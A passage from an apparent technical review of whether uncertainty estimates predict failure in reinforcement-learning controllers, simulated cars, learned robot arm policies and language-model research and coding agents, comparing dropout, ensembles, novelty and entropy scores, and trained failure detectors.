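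Even a perfect estimate of unfamiliarity would not distinguish successful endings from failed ones on this grid. No training episode had a goal in the left half, so every step of a mirrored episode was unfamiliar, including the last step before the goal. Uncertainty should therefore have been high at the end of successful mirrored episodes too.

In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues changed the environments in smaller steps. On the grid, they moved the start and goal areas towards each other one column at a time. They also trained a simulated lunar lander with its pad in the upper left of the scene, then gradually moved the pad towards the lower right. They classed a step as unfamiliar if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. If the uncertainties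 followed a bell curve, this threshold would wrongly flag about 16% of the training steps.

They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that really came from a changed world) with recall (the share of changed-world steps that the method flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the grid, the ensembles' scores ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one. On the lander, the best score was 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

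The lowest ensemble F1 score, 0.674, is only slightly above the 0.667 that flagging every step would give if half of the steps came from the changed world (a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1). But the task was also partly impossible, because the changed world overlapped with the training world. After the smallest change, four of the five possible starting columns and four of the five goal columns were the same as in training. In 64% of episodes, both the start and the goal were in columns used in training, yet every step of those episodes counted as unfamiliar.

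Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with return. On both the grid and the lander, the ensembles' uncertainty rose and the return fell as the world changed more. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between two of the changed grids even though the return also fell. These comparisons used averages of 30 runs for each world, so they can't show whether the worst runs in a given world had the highest uncertainty. A lower return on the grid doesn't imply danger either, because the controller loses a point for each extra step and nothing on the grid can harm it.

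### Why the studies disagree

The results for dropout and ensembles might differ because of the task, the quantity measured or the dropout rate. Charpentier and colleagues' 2022 tests of both methods, also on a lunar lander, help to separate these explanations. They replaced the lander's whole state with random numbers at every step and checked whether epistemic uncertainty could distinguish the altered environment from the original. Neither dropout nor an ensemble distinguished them well, but an evidential network and a method that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process both did very well.

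| Study | Uncertainty about | Dropout rate for estimates | Result for dropout | Result for ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2019 | Value | 5% or learned | Unreliable | Reliable |
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020 | Value | Learned | Unreliable | Mostly reliable |
| Charpentier and colleagues, 2022 | Value | 20% | Poor | Poor |
| Flögel and colleagues, revised 2025 | Features and actions | 50% | More sensitive | Less sensitive |

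The task alone can't explain the disagreement, because ensembles did well on one lander and poorly on another. The type of change may matter more, since moving the landing pad produces states that still resemble the training states, while random numbers can produce states that no flight would reach. Charpentier and colleagues had warned that ensembles offer no guarantee for such extreme inputs.

The design of the ensemble may also matter. In one version, Sedlmeier and colleagues added the output of a fixed random network to each head, which improved the scores on the lander. During training, the heads learn to compensate for this addition in familiar states, but they are not trained to do so elsewhere, so their outputs should differ more in unfamiliar states. The number of networks seems less important. Charpentier and colleagues used 80 in their main experiments and found little difference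 between 10 and 80 on a simpler task.

Differences in what the studies measured better explain the dropout results. Dropout failed in all three studies that measured uncertainty about value and did better in the one that measured features and actions. A critic's training targets contain its own predictions and keep changing as it learns, which may prevent its dropout estimate from settling. Flögel and colleagues did not use dropout in their critic, to avoid making its targets unstable. But these differences don't explain why ensembles worked in two of the value studies and not in the third.

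The dropout rate could matter too. In the 2019 grid experiment, a rate of 5% switched off about three of the 64 neurons in a layer on each pass, so the passes used almost identical networks. Flögel and colleagues trained with a rate of 10% and raised it to 50% for their estimates, which would switch off 32 neurons in a layer of 64. They found that a suitable rate was crucial for telling different kinds of noise apart. But when Charpentier and colleagues tried rates from 10 to 50% on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the rate made little difference. They describe a single rate for each model, so their result doesn't show what would happen if a critic used a low rate in training and a much higher one for its estimates.

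Sedlmeier and colleagues favour a different explanation, taken from research on image classification. Dropout switches neurons off, so each pass uses a smaller network, and the passes resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. That would explain their own results but not those of Flögel and colleagues, who found dropout to be the more sensitive method.

The studies also measured success differently. The ensemble of Flögel and colleagues was less sensitive than dropout, but the switch it triggered still prevented 79% of collisions under observation noise. The dropout estimates on the mirrored grid had a more serious fault, sometimes ranking the two worlds in the wrong order. Testing both methods on the same controller, with uncertainty about features, actions and value and several dropout rates, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

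### A lander that survived despite its uncertainty

Charpentier and colleagues also published videos that show a lander and its uncertainty during the flight. The videos include the ends of individual episodes, which can't be seen in the averages. The uncertainty came from their evidential network, not from dropout or an ensemble.

In the original world, the craft landed correctly and its epistemic uncertainty was lower after touchdown. With strong noise in its state readings, uncertainty was much higher, especially near the ground just before it crashed. These two flights fit the idea that low uncertainty at the end marks a normal finish and high uncertainty marks a failure. A third flight, with weaker noise, fits less well because the craft avoided crashing but its uncertainty still rose as it moved away from the landing zone. An alarm triggered by rising uncertainty could have gone off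 on both this flight and the one that crashed.

The way the researchers added noise could explain part of the pattern. They multiplied the state by 1 + x, where x is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, so larger readings tended to get larger errors. The simulator measures the craft's position relative to the pad, so these errors grew with the craft's distance from the pad and with its speed. Uncertainty could therefore rise far from the pad or during a fast descent because the readings were worse there, even if the network had no information about the danger of a crash.

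The noise on the flight that crashed was also extreme, with a strength of 2.0 compared with 0.5 on the flight that survived. Depending on whether this number is the standard deviation or the variance, 24 to 31% of the random factors would be negative at strength 2.0, compared with 2 to 8% at strength 0.5. A negative factor reverses the sign of a reading, so a craft to the left of the pad would appear to be on its right. A rise in estimated unfamiliarity is unsurprising under the stronger noise, and three videos are too few to show whether the estimate would distinguish crashes from landings at the same noise level.

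Charpentier and colleagues also disturbed the lander's actions and found this type of change the hardest for all their methods to detect. None of the methods is guaranteed to detect it. Each state may still look familiar when an engine responds wrongly, as with the waxed floor. Similarly, in the pedestrian experiments, action noise raised the dropout estimate for features less than half as fast as observation noise of the same nominal strength.

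They argue that an ideal controller would either keep working in a changed world or have high uncertainty there. By this standard, high uncertainty on the third flight was unnecessary, because the controller kept working despite the noise. An engineer might still want the warning, since the next flight in the same conditions could go worse.

### A cart-pole episode before failure

In 2025, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues studied failures in a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright while it moves to different positions. An episode fails if the cart travels more than 2.4 m from the centre or the pole tilts more than about 23 degrees. One policy moves the cart towards its current goal, and a separate safety policy takes over when its critics estimate that the risk is too high.

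With the researchers' preferred thresholds, all the failures happened while the safety policy was in control. The switching rule had responded to the danger too late. To find out why, they plotted the disagreement among the safety critics during one failed episode, which they describe as typical. The disagreement became very large before the failure, and they conclude that the safety policy probably had little training in those states.

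This need not contradict the theory that uncertainty about value falls as a crash approaches, because that theory describes cases where the critics already expect the crash and the states along the way are equally familiar. Uncertainty can rise sharply when a cart moves from well-known states into barely known ones. The failures also depended heavily on the safety policy's earlier training. One safety policy had no failures in three runs, while the worst had more than 25, which is consistent with some policies having larger gaps in their training than others.

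The plot would be much more informative beside a successful episode, ideally one in which the safety policy took over and saved the pole. If disagreement rose just as much in most rescues, the rise would show that the cart was in an unusual position but not that it was about to fail.

False alarms matter because failures were rare. The worst run had 27 failures in at least 1,000 episodes. If disagreement also spiked in 10% of the successes, most alarms would be false. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest adding disagreement to the switching rule in future work, and a test of that rule would have to count false alarms.

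### Driving and the seconds before a crash

Early results from simulated cars were more promising. In 2018, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal reported in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that uncertainty estimates could predict crashes up to five seconds in advance. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time, five times the stopping distance in the earlier wall example. Five seconds was the maximum, however, and a typical warning could be much shorter.

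They found mutual information the most promising signal for networks that choose among a fixed set of options. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose a network makes two passes to choose between steering left and right. If one pass gives left a probability of 90% and the other gives right 90%, the average is 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both passes give 50% to each side, the mutual information is zero. The measure therefore rises when the passes disagree, but not when they all rate the options as equally likely.

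In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared dropout and ensembles by checking whether uncertainty rose before a simulated car left the road. The car either met unfamiliar conditions or drove with deliberately damaged versions of its network. Both methods caught many of these failures several seconds in advance. Both also did better than two existing detectors, one based on how well a network can reconstruct the camera image and the other on which parts of the image the driving network uses. The ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks.

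The driving network outputs steering commands rather than predictions of value, yet ensembles did better than dropout. This makes it less likely that the earlier disagreement came from differences in the quantity measured. Engineers can't assume that dropout is better whenever they measure uncertainty about actions.

Ensembles caught most failures, which is encouraging, but they missed some. When a car leaves the road without an alarm, every network may have made the same mistake with high confidence. A test without false alarms also doesn't prove that there will never be any. If an alarm stays silent in 100 independent ten-second stretches of normal driving, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per stretch (at 95% confidence), or one false alarm every five or six minutes.

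The results also depend on the warning window, the period before a crash in which an alarm counts as a prediction. If the window extends to the moment when the car leaves the road, an alarm at the last decision counts as a success even though it leaves no time to brake, but the same alarm counts as a miss if the window ends two seconds earlier. A long window can also count alarms that are unrelated to the crash, since a brief rise in uncertainty five seconds before it may have had nothing to do with it. The share of equally long stretches of safe driving that contain an alarm shows how often this would happen by chance.

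## Robot manipulation: comparing successful and failed trials

Robot arms that learn from demonstrations still fail often enough for researchers to compare failed episodes with successful ones. Researchers run the same policy many times on a task such as folding a towel, label each episode a success or a failure, and check whether uncertainty scores differ between the two groups.

Nearly all of these studies score the whole episode. Some raise an alarm when the score of a single decision crosses a threshold, and others when the average or sum over a short window does. An alarm at any point marks the episode as a predicted failure, so the results show whether failed episodes were more uncertain at some point, but not whether the uncertainty estimate was high at the final step.

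### Detectors trained only on successes

Xu and colleagues tested their method, FAIL-Detect, in simulation on four tasks: putting a square nut on a peg (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), moving a can into a small bin (Can) and assembling a frame (Toolhang). For each task, their main policy ran 1,000 normal test episodes and 2,000 in which the camera moved partway through. The camera shift reduced the success rate from 77% to 53% on Toolhang and from 98% to 84% on Can.

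The paper compares nine scores. Picking the best score for each setting gives an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real robot. A score chosen in advance should be less accurate on average, because the best one varies by setting. The density score logpZO was the most consistent. It was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers). Random network distillation was in the top three in ten comparisons but came first in only two. The distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings never came first.

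Half of the 16 comparisons use weighted accuracy. Its published formula multiplies the share of failures caught by the share of episodes that *succeeded*. On Can, where 98% of normal episodes succeed, the measure therefore depends almost entirely on the share of failures caught, and false alarms hardly affect it. logpZO did best on weighted accuracy, while random network distillation did well on ordinary balanced accuracy.

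STAC, which measures how much consecutive plans disagree, was usually the slowest detector. On Square, successful episodes took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. This is mostly because its threshold applies to the sum of all scores so far, so STAC detects failures mainly by their length. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a threshold that varies over time, the detection time on Square fell to 119 steps. Detection became faster on all four tasks, although accuracy fell on Can and on Transport with the shifted camera.

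The tasks for a real two-armed robot were to fold a towel twice and to clean up a spill. The test sets had only 20 to 50 episodes each, and one set of 20 contained just two failures. Missing one of those failures would lower balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons, but with so few failures the ranking could easily change.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of score. Thresholds set under normal conditions raised many false alarms with changed towels, and those set from successful episodes under the changed conditions worked better. Setting the threshold for the crumpled towel took 17 successful episodes, so the robot has to operate in new conditions for a while before its alarm can be trusted there.

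*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if two scores are high at the same time, one for unfamiliar observations and one for the entropy of the generated actions. The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed the size of the blocks, the shape of the T, the initial shape of the rope and the starting position of the chair.

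The table averages the published balanced accuracies over the simulated and the real tasks. Detection time is measured as a fraction of the maximum episode length and covers only the failures the detector caught.

| Score | Accuracy, 3 simulated tasks | Accuracy, 2 real tasks | Detection time, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
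| STAC | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both scores | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

In the three simulations, the combined detector was no more accurate than the entropy score alone. Its advantage came from the two real tasks, especially the chair, where it reached 0.96. The cluster distance had the earliest detection time only because it flagged almost everything, including 76% of successful episodes. On the chair task, its alarms came at the start.

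These figures are probably a little optimistic, because for each method the researchers used the window length and type of threshold that scored best across the same five tasks. This is fair to all the methods, but an engineer with a new task would have to choose both in advance.

Requiring both scores to be high mainly reduces false alarms. With the same type of threshold, an alarm that needed only one high score caught every failure but also went off in 95% of successes. Requiring both reduced false alarms to 35% of successes and still caught 91% of failures.

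FIPER's two scores, observation novelty and action entropy, were both clearly higher on average for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in changed ones, so they contain some information about failure beyond unfamiliarity. But a difference in averages doesn't guarantee an accurate alarm. The gap between failures and successes was smaller for action entropy than for observation novelty, yet action entropy was more accurate when each score was used alone.

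### What set off the alarms

Xu and colleagues looked at what the robot was doing when the logpZO score crossed its threshold. The score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper on Square, when the arms dropped the hammer on Transport, and when a fold failed in the towel task. They consider this encouraging because the alarms coincide with events that a person can recognise as failures.

This is less encouraging for an engineer who wants to prevent failures, because an alarm that sounds when the hammer falls detects the failure without predicting it, as with the dropped cup in the theory section. The examples don't show whether the score was already slightly raised a second earlier.

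Xu and colleagues observed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on the robot's own state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. A gripper that has dropped its nut may close further than in any successful trial, and the score would then rise even if the network ignored the images. Relying on the robot's state would work well for detecting dropped objects, but it would not help if the gripper held the wrong object securely, because the state would look normal.

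### New positions, backgrounds and objects

The policies in those two studies each learned a single task, but vision-language-action models can perform many. These models start from a network trained on large amounts of internet text and images, then train further on robot demonstrations, so one policy can follow instructions such as "put the mushroom on the plate". They can also fail badly when a familiar scene changes.

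Lee and Har tested one such model, π₀.₅, on LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO moves objects, replaces the surroundings, or changes the colour, texture or size of objects, but the robot's job stays the same. Applying the three kinds of change to the four LIBERO suites gives 12 test conditions, each with 500 episodes. The score for an episode was the highest average over five consecutive decisions.

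The values in the table below are AUROCs averaged over the four suites, except in the last column. That column counts the conditions in which a score's threshold missed more than 60% of failures or raised false alarms in more than 60% of successes. Lee and Har exclude these conditions from their average detection times.

| Score | Moved objects | New surroundings | Altered objects | Conditions with a poor threshold |
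|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 10 of 12 |
| Random network distillation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 8 of 12 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 5 of 12 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2 of 12 |
| Variance after weight changes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0 of 12 |

Small random changes to the policy's weights gave the best average AUROC, 0.87, compared with 0.84 for entropy. Entropy did better when only the surroundings changed. The two novelty scores did worst, probably because successful episodes in a changed scene are unfamiliar too. In one suite with new surroundings, both novelty scores triggered alarms less than 4% of the way through the episode on average, before the robot had time to make many mistakes.

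Lee and Har used the thresholds from the original LIBERO unchanged on the altered version. With these thresholds, the weight-change score had an average balanced accuracy of 0.76, ranging from 0.61 in the worst condition to 0.91 in the best. In the suite of long tasks with moved objects, its AUROC was 0.85 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.67. The score still ranked these episodes fairly well, but the original threshold was no longer suitable.

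Longer failures could inflate these AUROCs, because each episode's score is a maximum and a longer episode has more chances to reach a high value. The mix of ten tasks in each suite could also inflate them. If π₀.₅ has high uncertainty in every attempt at a hard task and low uncertainty in attempts at an easy one, the score can separate failures from successes without showing which attempts at the hard task will fail. Keller and colleagues found this problem in evaluations of another policy on LIBERO's long tasks. In those evaluations, a score performed well mainly by identifying tasks that the demonstrations covered poorly. The evaluations were only a weak test of rankings within a task, because chance strongly affected each attempt's outcome.

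Lee and Har also tested a real robot on a single task, so differences between tasks could not affect the result. The robot had learned to put a green cup in a box, but the cup was black in all 50 test episodes. Random network distillation, one of the weaker scores in simulation, had the highest AUROC at 0.95, followed by the weight-change score at 0.86, the variance of sampled actions at 0.80 and entropy at 0.72. The cup's colour alone can't explain how well random network distillation separated successes from failures, because the cup was black in both. The score must have responded to something that differed between them, such as where the cup or the arm ended up.

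Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one task. A robot that has always put the same cup in the same box has a narrow range of familiar states, and most departures from it are mistakes. But the test included only 20 failures. On average, alarms from random network distillation also came 60% of the way through the failed episodes, later than those from any other score.

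### Alarms before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues marked when each failure began so they could check whether alarms came in time. They ran two vision-language-action models in simulation and one of them, GR00T, on a real arm, where it failed in 254 of 399 episodes. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that takes the model's internal features as input at every decision. Unlike the uncertainty scores discussed so far, it is trained on labelled failures.

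Their main measure is the share of failures caught by the time the mistake began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score about 20 at best, because they catch failures at the same rate as they flag successes. The table gives results for GR00T on familiar tasks and on tasks absent from the detector's training. "New skill" means that a whole type of action, such as pushing a button, was absent from that training.

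| Detector | Simulation, familiar | Simulation, new task | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 40 | 39 | 48 | 26 |
| SAFE (best version) | 65 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70 | 31 | 16 | 43 | 20 |
| STAC | 21 | 28 | 22 | not tested | not tested |

SAFE also uses labelled failures, as does the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how much closer an embedding is to past failures than to past successes. STAC is the only detector in the table that uses no labels, and its early-warning results in these simulations were close to chance. The comparison was not entirely fair to STAC, because it used ten sampled plans per decision, while Xu and colleagues used 256 and warned that smaller samples make the score less reliable.

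Detectors trained on failures were therefore much better at warning early, but mainly on tasks they had trained on. On new tasks, the real-robot results were only slightly better than chance. The simple distance measure declined most, from giving the best early warnings on familiar simulated tasks to performing below chance when the skill was new.

With a conformal threshold set for 20% false alarms, the detector caught 73% of failures in time on familiar simulated tasks. It also raised false alarms in 19% of successes, and 86% of its alarms were correct. About 58% of the episodes failed, so by Bayes' rule the detector must have caught roughly 80% of failures in total. This means something like one failure in ten set off an alarm only after the mistake had begun. These estimates are approximate because the published values are averages over 14 runs. On new tasks, the detector caught 62% of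 failures in time with the same threshold, and false alarms were about twice as common.

A detector can easily learn to recognise the consequences of a failure instead of its causes. Podolinsky and colleagues normally trained on the part of each failed episode before the mistake. When they also labelled everything after the mistake as failure, and treated only the last 2.4 seconds before it as a warning sign, the early-warning score on familiar simulated tasks fell from 68 to 24. A robot fumbling around a dropped cup is easy to recognise, and if most of the training examples look like this, the detector can fit them without learning the subtler signs that come earlier.

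Labelled failures are also less useful when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They then trained SAFE and set its threshold on data that included added episodes with similar changes. This improved the detector for all four combinations of policy and setting, most clearly for the policy OpenVLA in simulation, where their measure of separation rose from 0.59 to 0.80.

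Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate that measure from nine alarm settings, and it differs from the usual AUROC. A rule that flags every episode gets 0 on their measure but would get 0.5 on the usual one. The detectors still have room to improve. For one policy on the real robot, SAFE had an F1 of 0.41 and the improved version 0.54, but flagging every episode would have given 0.73. Most of the improved detector's gains came from new data, which engineers can collect only for changes they can foresee.

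### Failures that leave the policy confident

In one of Lee and Har's test conditions, most scores could barely distinguish failed episodes from successful ones. This condition used the LIBERO suite about handling different objects, with the objects moved to new positions, and π₀.₅ succeeded in only 21% of episodes. The AUROC was 0.37 for the cluster distance, 0.43 for entropy and 0.48 for the variance of sampled actions. The weight-change score did best, with 0.64.

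Failed episodes tend to be longer, which should raise an AUROC based on each episode's maximum uncertainty. Values below 0.5 therefore suggest that the policy was no more uncertain in its failures than in its successes, and perhaps less. An AUROC near 0.5 could also mean that it was uncertain in both. But the policy may have failed confidently because it was repeating memorised movements. Lee and Har cite research in which vision-language-action models did this and ignored the instruction. A robot that reaches for the place where an object stood in every demonstration would make a very familiar movement, and its sampled plans could all include it.

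The weight-change score sometimes detects memorised movements. In another episode, π₀.₅ picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate used to be. The score crossed its threshold before the bowl reached the wrong place. Lee and Har chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such warnings come in time.

Picking up the wrong object is probably the failure that most often leaves a policy confident. If the instruction asks for the mug and the robot takes the bowl, the view and the grasp may be as familiar as in a success. The only sign of a mistake is the mismatch between the instruction and the movement. An uncertainty score based only on camera features can't detect this mismatch, and sampled actions will agree with each other if the policy consistently reaches for the bowl.

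Acting on the wrong object can be a very common kind of failure. It accounted for 37% of the 1,258 failures in the main simulated dataset of Podolinsky and colleagues, more than any other category. On the real robot it accounted for 1%, and more than half of the failures were poor grasps. Studies of confident failures could therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the tasks they include.

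Wrong-object failures also begin early. In that simulated dataset, the mistake came after 5.8 seconds on average, while episodes that ran out of time ended at 60 seconds. If a robot picked up the wrong object after six seconds and continued to the time limit, its final-step estimate would come 54 seconds after the mistake. By then the robot might be holding a bowl still over a table, or it might have reached a state it had never encountered. The final estimate would depend more on what happened in those 54 seconds than on the mistake itself.

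A robot can be stuck and still have low uncertainty. Hovering over a cup is a normal part of every successful grasp, so a robot that hovers there for 20 seconds may have low novelty the whole time. Its consecutive plans may also agree perfectly, which would make its STAC score low. The original version of STAC included a second monitor, which used a vision-language model to check whether the robot was making progress on the task. Xu and colleagues left this monitor out of their tests because it would have slowed the detector down. A threshold that varies over time can also help detect a stuck robot if the score would normally have fallen by that stage. However, a robot that loops or freezes can have high uncertainty. For example, it might hover because its plans keep changing, which could make an action score high.

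Podolinsky and colleagues found that robots got stuck or made no progress in 14% of failures in the main simulated dataset, and in between 25 and 30% of failures in two smaller ones. These counts don't measure how certain the robots were at the time. The evidence that robots are confident when they get stuck or act on the wrong object therefore comes mostly from how the scores work and from the near-chance results for moved objects.

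Successful and failed trials differ most clearly when the robot drops an object. A slip changes the observations abruptly, so it is easier to detect than a wrong choice, even if the alarm comes late.

The policy's internal features sometimes contain information that isn't visible in its actions. When GR00T was about to put a bowl in the right compartment of a dish rack instead of the left, the failure-trained detector raised an alarm before the robot let go. The detector also predicted the type of failure better than chance. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction was correct in 26% of cases, averaged over the types, compared with 14% for always predicting the most common type. On a new task for the real robot, it was correct in 22% of cases, barely above the 20% baseline.

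### Difficult movements at the end of a success

The opposite problem is that a successful episode can end with high uncertainty, because some tasks finish with their most difficult movement. A robot that inserts a vial into a rack can carry it through open space with an error of several millimetres, but the same error at the hole may stop the vial from going in. Networks that learned from slightly different demonstrations may therefore disagree most at the end, even when the insertion succeeds. In a task that ends with the robot holding the vial in the air, the grasp is more delicate than the ending and comes much earlier.

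*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for chemistry laboratories that must handle both kinds of task. It lifts vials for inspection, moves them between instruments and inserts them into racks. The paper cites earlier work on laboratory robots in which most failures happened during the final stages of placement. Uncertainty at the end of an insertion could therefore signal either a real danger or a harmless difficulty.

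The controller averages the actions of 15 networks and uses their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For each task, Jones and colleagues recorded ten human demonstrations and used software to generate 4,000 variations of them. Each network trained on a random quarter of these variations. If a situation appears in neither the demonstrations nor the variations, it is missing from all 15 networks' training data, and the networks would not necessarily disagree about it.

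Jones and colleagues use successful episodes to set a disagreement threshold for each of seven action components. They collect each component's disagreement at every step of those episodes and choose a threshold that is higher than a given share of the values. During a run, the controller counts how often each component's disagreement exceeds its threshold within a short recent window, rather than relying on the final-step estimate alone. If this happens often enough for at least three components, a rule-based backup controller takes over.

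Setting a single threshold from all steps is risky when a task has a difficult ending. For example, a successful insertion might have 200 decisions, with a disagreement of 0.01 during the first 190 and 0.05 during the last ten, as the vial enters the rack. Because the last ten are only 5% of the steps, a threshold at the 90th percentile would be close to 0.01, and all ten would exceed it. If at least three components followed this pattern, the backup controller could take over near the end of every successful insertion.

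A time-varying threshold, like the one in FAIL-Detect, could allow for this if the robot reached the rack at about the same step in each episode. An engineer could also set a separate threshold for each phase of the task, such as grasp, transport and insertion. The engineer would then compare the final-step estimate only with estimates from the final steps of earlier insertions, and a high value would mean that this insertion was harder than usual.

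Jones and colleagues report that their system completed more tasks and caused fewer critical safety violations than a single learned policy. It also worked on a physical arm without further training. But the system has both an ensemble and a backup controller, which the single policy lacks. Averaging 15 networks can improve the actions even without using their disagreement. The rule-based controller might also be better at insertions in general, in which case switching to it near the rack would help whether or not the episode was about to fail. To separate these effects, one could let the backup controller take over at a fixed point in every episode and compare the results, or count how many of the interrupted episodes the ensemble would have completed by itself.

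## Software agents: confidence at the last step and earlier

Software agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. Most have no body, so they can't fall over or collide with things, but they are relevant here because one study directly compares uncertainty at the last step with uncertainty earlier in the same runs. The robot studies in the previous section didn't make this comparison.

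### Halfway and at the end

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues gave five language models 646 questions from three research benchmarks. The questions in BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, are about obscure facts that take a lot of browsing to find, while those in Humanity's Last Exam are expert-level and cover many subjects. The agents could search the web and read pages up to 80 times per run. Each model tried each question eight times, and a language model checked the final answers against the correct ones.

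At every step, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also calculated four scores from the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment it wrote. They used only models with openly available weights, because closed models don't provide these probabilities.

Stated confidence at the last step separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through the runs, no score had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Classifiers trained on five scores together did no better than stated confidence alone.

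The difference is large in practice. On average, 62 of every 100 runs failed. An alarm for final confidence below 90 would catch about 47 of those failures and wrongly flag about six successes. With the same threshold halfway through, the alarm would flag about 93 of the 100 runs, including roughly 33 of the 38 that were going to succeed. (These counts are approximate, because they combine averages over the 15 combinations.)

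The threshold has to be high because the agents were overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, while only 31% of the runs in that comparison succeeded. At the end, it was still 65%. This overconfidence doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. In their main prompt, Li and colleagues asked the agent at each tool call how likely that step was to find relevant information, not how likely the agent was to answer correctly. An agent could be right that its next search will be useful and still fail. With two other prompts, tested on one model and two benchmarks, confidence was again a weak predictor until close to the end. But in both of those, they asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer, not how likely the agent was to succeed by any path. An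 agent that gave its current path a 20% chance, then changed its approach and succeeded, may have judged that first path accurately.

### Changing direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent must identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally combines the two clues. Its early confidence scores therefore apply to searches that it soon abandons. Its confidence falls from 70% to 55% over the four searches, then rises to 95% after it finds the right man.

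To count the switches, they searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On 200 hand-labelled runs, this method almost never raised a false alarm but missed about a quarter of the switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, averaging 8.5 per run, but in only 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome in the five steps before the last switch and became more closely related in the five steps after it. Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and poor predictions, so Li and colleagues also split one model's BrowseComp runs by difficulty. In all three difficulty groups, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 one step before the last switch and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it.

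This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Five steps after its last switch, the agent is also closer to the end of the run, and agents have more evidence by then even if they haven't changed direction. The late rise in AUROC also appeared on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch. Comparing runs with and without switches at the same distance from the end would help separate the two explanations.

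A comparison with coding tasks provides better evidence. A coding agent's earlier steps limit what it can still do, because a command can delete a file or break a program, while a search leaves the web unchanged. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agents switched about a quarter as often as on BrowseComp, and their confidence halfway through a task was more informative. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for the three models tested on both kinds of task.

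| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Coding, halfway | Coding, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

### Other early signals

An agent's stated confidence may miss early signs of failure that other methods can detect. Li and colleagues had a second language model watch GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

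Detectors trained on labelled runs can predict failure earlier still. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models that played a crafting game or shopped on a simulated website. In the first round, scores based on the agents' visible behaviour, including word probabilities, were barely better than chance. The classifiers already did at least as well in that round as those scores did at their best, two or three rounds later. With the alarm set to let 90% of successful runs finish, stopping the flagged runs early reduced the amount of generated text by 25 to 60%, depending on the model and task.

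These tasks were much shorter than web research, and over a third of the runs ended within two rounds. As in the robot tests that mixed easy and hard tasks, a classifier may also detect that a task is hard rather than that a run has gone wrong. The signal was weak in a third environment, the simulated household ALFWorld.

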